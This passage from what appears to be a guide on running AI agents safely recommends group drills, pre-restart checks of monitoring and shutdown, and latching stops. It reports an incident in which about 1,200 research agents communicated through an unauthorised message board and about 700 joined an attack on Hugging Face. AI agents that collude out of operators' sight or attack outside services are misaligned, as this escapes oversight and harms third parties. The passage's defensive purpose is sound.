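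Agents that work together need to be drilled as a group. Homeland Security Newswire supports this with an incident during OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary office assistants. But it shows that agents can be connected in ways their operators did not plan, and a drill that stops one agent at a time could miss such connections.

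Safeguards also need testing before a restart. In October 2026, three US government agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these organisations should check that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. Smaller organisations could sensibly do the same.

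A stopped agent should stay stopped until a person restarts it, like a machine with a latching emergency stop. It should have no valid credentials until a person issues new ones, and it should be unable to issue them itself. That person should clear the old task queue before restarting the agent. Otherwise, it could resume with the next queued task, such as paying an invoice.
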